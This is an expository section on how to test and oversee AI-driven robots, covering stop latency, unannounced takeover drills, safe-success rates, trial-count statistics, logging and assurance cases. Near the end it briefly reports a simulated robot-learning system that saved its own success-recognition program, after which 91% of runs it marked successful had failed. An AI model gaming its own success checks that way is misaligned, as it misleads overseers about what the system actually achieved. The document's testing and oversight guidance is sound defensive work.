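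#### From a software signal to a standstill

A log entry that reads "stop sent" doesn't show that the wheels stopped. *Physical AI* (2026) accepts measurements as safety evidence only when they are tied to the physical response of the whole robot. It also calls for reporting the slowest response times and the share of missed deadlines. If one stop in a hundred starts 0.5 s late, the average response time hardly changes, but the robot and an approaching person move another 1.55 m closer together during that delay.

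Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, tested this chain on a Unitree G1 humanoid. They interrupted its safety connection in four ways, including switching off the wireless access point and stopping the safety controller, with three trials each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in all 12 trials, within 0.5 to 1.3 s. The slowest stop took longer than the paper's worst-case response time of 1.1 s. That figure seems to include only the usual radio delay of up to 39 ms, although the system waits up to 192 ms before it treats the connection as lost. Using the longer wait raises the worst case to about 1.27 s. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the extra 0.2 s requires another 0.3 m of separation from the robot.

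### Unannounced takeover drills

People need testing under the conditions in which they work. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that companies should stop treating a reviewer's presence as evidence of control and should instead test whether reviewers can use their own judgement.

In a drill, the system stages a problem during an ordinary shift, while the supervisor is dealing with other robots. It might show recorded video of a blocked aisle and attribute it to a robot that is parked, so that a wrong response can't harm anyone. Staff know that drills happen but not when. The company measures how long the supervisor takes to notice the problem and to act effectively, whether the action is right, and how long other robots wait in the meantime. The drill fails if the supervisor acts later than the design allows, chooses an action that would increase the risk, or chooses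 the right action but can't carry it out because the login or connection blocks the command.

A supervisor who expects a drill every week is probably more alert than one at a site without drills, so the results apply only while the drills continue. Drills also stop working if the company punishes people for poor results, because staff will then warn one another about upcoming drills.

Published tests are still far from real operating conditions. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a study in which five participants could take control of a real research vessel during a sea trial. They were told to imagine being a captain responsible for ten ferries, to monitor a vessel with an anomaly, and to take over if necessary. Such a study can reveal a confusing screen, but it can't measure how long an unprepared captain with ten real ferries would need to take over.

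### Safe and unsafe success

A test run has two results: whether the robot completed the task, and whether it stayed within the safety limits. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* combines them into four outcomes. For the warehouse robot, they could look like this:

- *Safe success:* it delivers the box and keeps its distance from people.
- *Unsafe success:* it delivers the box after passing someone too closely at full speed.
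- *Safe failure:* it can't grasp the box, so it folds its arm and asks for help.
- *Unsafe failure:* it drops the box into the aisle.

The *safe-success rate* is the number of safe successes divided by the number of all runs. Suppose two robots each make 1,000 deliveries:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 860 | 890 |
| Unsafe success | 90 | 10 |
| Safe failure | 30 | 95 |
| Unsafe failure | 20 | 5 |
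| Task success rate | 95% | 90% |
| Safe-success rate | 86% | 89% |

Robot A completes more deliveries, but Robot B completes more of them safely. Their safe-success rates differ by only three percentage points, while Robot A has 110 unsafe runs and Robot B has 15. The safe-success rate can hide this difference because a robot that refuses every task and one that crashes every time both score zero. A buyer therefore needs all four counts.

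Many benchmarks miss unsafe behaviour in successful runs because they score only the end result. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) criticises a collection of more than 1,000 household tasks for scoring only the final state of the objects. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 had the highest task success on simulated manipulation tasks, but 40.99% of its runs were successful and unsafe. RoboBrain2.0, a model designed for robots, had a higher safety rate.

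*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), by contrast, found that stronger robot policies were generally also safer. One of them, OpenVLA-oft, completed 48% of its tasks, and 12.5% of those successes were unsafe, compared with 37.5% of successes for a policy called ACT. Better perception and control plausibly prevent some collisions. But OpenVLA-oft was still unsafe in about 21% of all runs, including failed ones, so being safer than other policies doesn't make it safe enough for an aisle with people in it.

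The rate also depends on what counts as a violation, which the tester has to decide in advance. If the force limit is 200 N, a yes-or-no rule counts a contact of 201 N the same as one of 500 N. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) therefore measures severity as well, and found that policies rank differently on how often they complete tasks unsafely than on how severe their violations are.

### How many uneventful trials are enough

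If a robot fails in a share p of trials, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the robot needs to complete about 3,000 trials without a failure, which takes 250 hours at five minutes per trial. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4,700 trials. At the same confidence level, the humanoid's 12 successful stops are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%.

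The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, warn that trials that share scenes or resets are less independent than the formula assumes. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 150 repetitions in each of 20 aisle layouts, and the layout alone determines whether the robot fails. The tester then has only 20 independent results, which can't rule out a failure rate of 14%.

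Fault injection makes it practical to test rare combinations of failures. Suppose the scanner freezes once in 10,000 lifts. The chance of seeing a freeze in 3,000 ordinary lifts is only 26%. If engineers freeze it deliberately 299 times and the robot stops correctly every time, they can be 95% confident that it fails to stop in fewer than 1 in 100 freezes. Combining the two rates, the scanner would freeze and the robot fail to stop in fewer than one in a million lifts. Showing this directly would take about three million ordinary lifts. The result is reliable only if the estimated rate of real freezes is accurate and the injected freezes resemble real ones.

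Testing takeovers also requires many drills. It takes 59 drills without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that supervisors fail less than 5% of the time. Ten supervisors doing one drill each per week would need about six weeks, but repeated drills with the same people are not fully independent.

### Why few interventions prove little

Companies like to report that people rarely have to intervene. Suppose supervisors took over the warehouse robots 20 times in September and 4 times in October. The robots may have improved, but the drop could also have other causes.

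The supervisors may have missed problems. If 40 situations in October needed a person and staff noticed one in ten, they would also have intervened four times. The drills help detect missed problems because the company knows how many it staged. The robots may also have made fewer trips or met fewer people. Twenty interventions in 5,000 trips is the same rate as four in 1,000, and even the rate looks better in a month when few people are in the aisles.

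Supervision may also have shifted from takeovers to other work. Luo and colleagues point out that takeovers can fall while total oversight rises. People may spend less time controlling the robot but more time demonstrating tasks, labelling outcomes, auditing, maintaining the checking software and approving changes. If takeovers fall from 20 hours a week to 5 while this other work rises from 10 hours to 30, total human work rises from 30 hours to 35. The change may still be an improvement, since a correction made in advance is safer than a rescue. But the company can't claim that the robot needs less supervision, and it should report the types of work separately.

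A success rate can also include tasks that a person rescued. If the robot's grasp starts to slip and a person completes the lift, the box still arrives, and a simple count records a success. The test record should credit the robot only with what it did before the person took over.

### What the log has to contain

To sort such cases afterwards, investigators need more than the list of control changes described earlier. For a frozen scanner, a useful record might contain:

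- *Authority:* the planner held lease 12 for the wheels and arm. The fallback controller took over at 14:20:03.2.
- *Cause of the change:* the scanner data had reached the age limit.
- *What the monitor saw:* the last reading, from 14:20:03.0, showed nobody within 5 m.
- *Commands:* the planner proposed 1.5 m/s, but the motors carried out a stop. The robot stood still at 14:20:04.3.
- *What the person was shown:* a "scanner lost" message and a camera image from 14:20:04.5, both on screen at 14:20:05.1.
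- *What the person did:* the supervisor opened the camera view at 14:20:09 and requested an inspection at 14:20:21.
- *Configuration:* the versions of the planner, monitor and map, the gripper number and the latest brake test.

The log should record what appeared on the supervisor's screen, because a message the robot sent may never have reached the supervisor. It should also survive a crash of the robot's main computer. But recording people's actions can turn into surveillance, and the 2021 *Principles* ask for transparency and informed consent. A company can limit the detailed record to the minutes around an event and restrict who may read it. Someone still has to review the record, which Uber rarely did with the recordings of its Tempe operator.

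### Assurance cases and near misses

An *assurance case* is a written argument that connects a limited claim about safety to the evidence for it. For the warehouse robot, the claim might be that version 3.2, carrying at most 12 kg at up to 1.5 m/s in aisles 1 to 20, stops before touching a person who walks at up to 1.6 m/s, and restarts only when the aisle is clear. Each part of the argument needs its own evidence:

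| Part of the argument | Evidence | Changes that reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects people at 2.69 m or more | Tests with dummies of different heights and clothing | New scanner, moved shelves |
| The fallback controller takes over in time | Proof of the switching rule, injected controller faults | New computer, slower monitor |
| The brakes deliver 2 m/s² | Daily brake test, trials with the heaviest load | New gripper, new floor |
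| The robot stops if the monitor fails | Tests that kill or slow the monitor | Any update to the monitor or motor software |
| Supervisors restart it only when the aisle is clear | Takeover drills | New staff, new screen layout |

Writing the argument down exposes gaps. For instance, if the first two rows rely on the same simulator, an error in it weakens both. But the author usually wants the claim to be true, so a reviewer should look for a situation the argument leaves out, such as a person already under the machine, as in the Cruise crash.

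Near misses are a good source of such situations. For this robot, a near miss could be any time the gap to a person fell below the required distance without contact. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends reviewing unexpected stops, repeated retries and human corrections. After each event, the team should make the site safe, save the records, look for organisational as well as technical causes, and test the correction before the robot returns to service. It makes sense to add the event to the fault tests, so that the team notices if a later update brings the problem back. A rise in reported near misses may only mean that staff have started reporting them, so managers shouldn't set a target for reducing the number.

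### Changes that require new tests

Evidence can go out of date while the robot appears to work normally. The company should decide how much testing to repeat by tracing which parts of the assurance case a change affects.

A new model can move the robot in ways the monitor has never encountered, so the company has to set the alarm threshold again and repeat the controller-fault tests and the safe-success trials. It should compare results task by task, because the new model can do better on average and still drop a type of box that the old one handled.

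A new tool changes the robot's weight, reach and grip. A heavier gripper requires new braking and tipping tests even if the software hasn't changed.

At a *new site*, the floor, lighting, radio coverage and behaviour of people may differ, so the stopping and connection tests have to be repeated. *Staffing changes* are the easiest to overlook because nothing about the robot changes. Moving from ten robots per supervisor to twenty, or sending requests to a new control room, requires new takeover drills.

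Luo and colleagues want each check linked to the versions it covered, with a rule that marks the check as outdated when any of those versions changes. Going back to an older model isn't automatically safe, because it may not work with the newer map or monitor. When a new safeguard replaces an old one, *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) requires the controllers to be compatible and the robot to be in a physical state from which it can recover. For the warehouse robot, that means installing the safeguard while the robot is parked with its arm folded.

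The robot can do some of this checking itself. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the robot compare a model of its own condition with a model of the limits under which it was certified. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second drops to 10, the robot can detect the difference and respond. But someone has to tell it if the night shift loses a supervisor.

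### Who checks

Outside checking is strongest for standard components. Engineers have established methods for estimating how often light curtains, emergency-stop buttons and safety controllers fail dangerously. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens example of a conventional emergency stop with 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour. Demonstrating that rate by running the equipment would take about 400 million hours without a failure, so the figure is instead based on failure data for the parts, duplicated hardware and automatic self-checks. The same methods cover the humanoid's external safety equipment but not its balancing software, for which no such data exist. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim certification for the whole robot.

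According to Fisher, Collins and colleagues, certification means only that an independent body considers the risk legally acceptable. It is often based on the assumption that engineers can list all the hazards in advance, which is hard to defend for a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language.

Officials investigate some driverless car crashes, and Nuro says they also review its remote assistants in California. But the figures on staffing, delay and training come from the companies.

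For robots run by learned policies or language models, the evidence on monitors and fallback comes almost entirely from the teams that built them, who also chose the faults, set the limits and judged the results. Ding and colleagues work for Siemens and tested a safety chain built largely from Siemens parts. They left false stops and a full set of stopping distances to a later study. This doesn't make the results wrong, and several of these teams report their own failures in detail. Independent comparisons exist for the policies themselves. Luo and colleagues describe RoboArena, in which evaluators across seven institutions compare pairs of policies without knowing which is which. RoboArena ranks the policies but does not test the monitors and takeover arrangements around them.

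Automated judges need an outside check too. In one simulated case that Luo and colleagues cite, a robot-learning system saved its own program for recognising success, and 91% of the 699 later runs that the program marked as successful had actually failed.

A warehouse that buys a robot can close part of the gap itself. It can ask for the four outcome counts and the raw logs, and choose some test situations that the manufacturer hasn't seen. It can also spend an afternoon running the simplest fault tests on its own floor, such as disconnecting the network and moving a dummy into the aisle.
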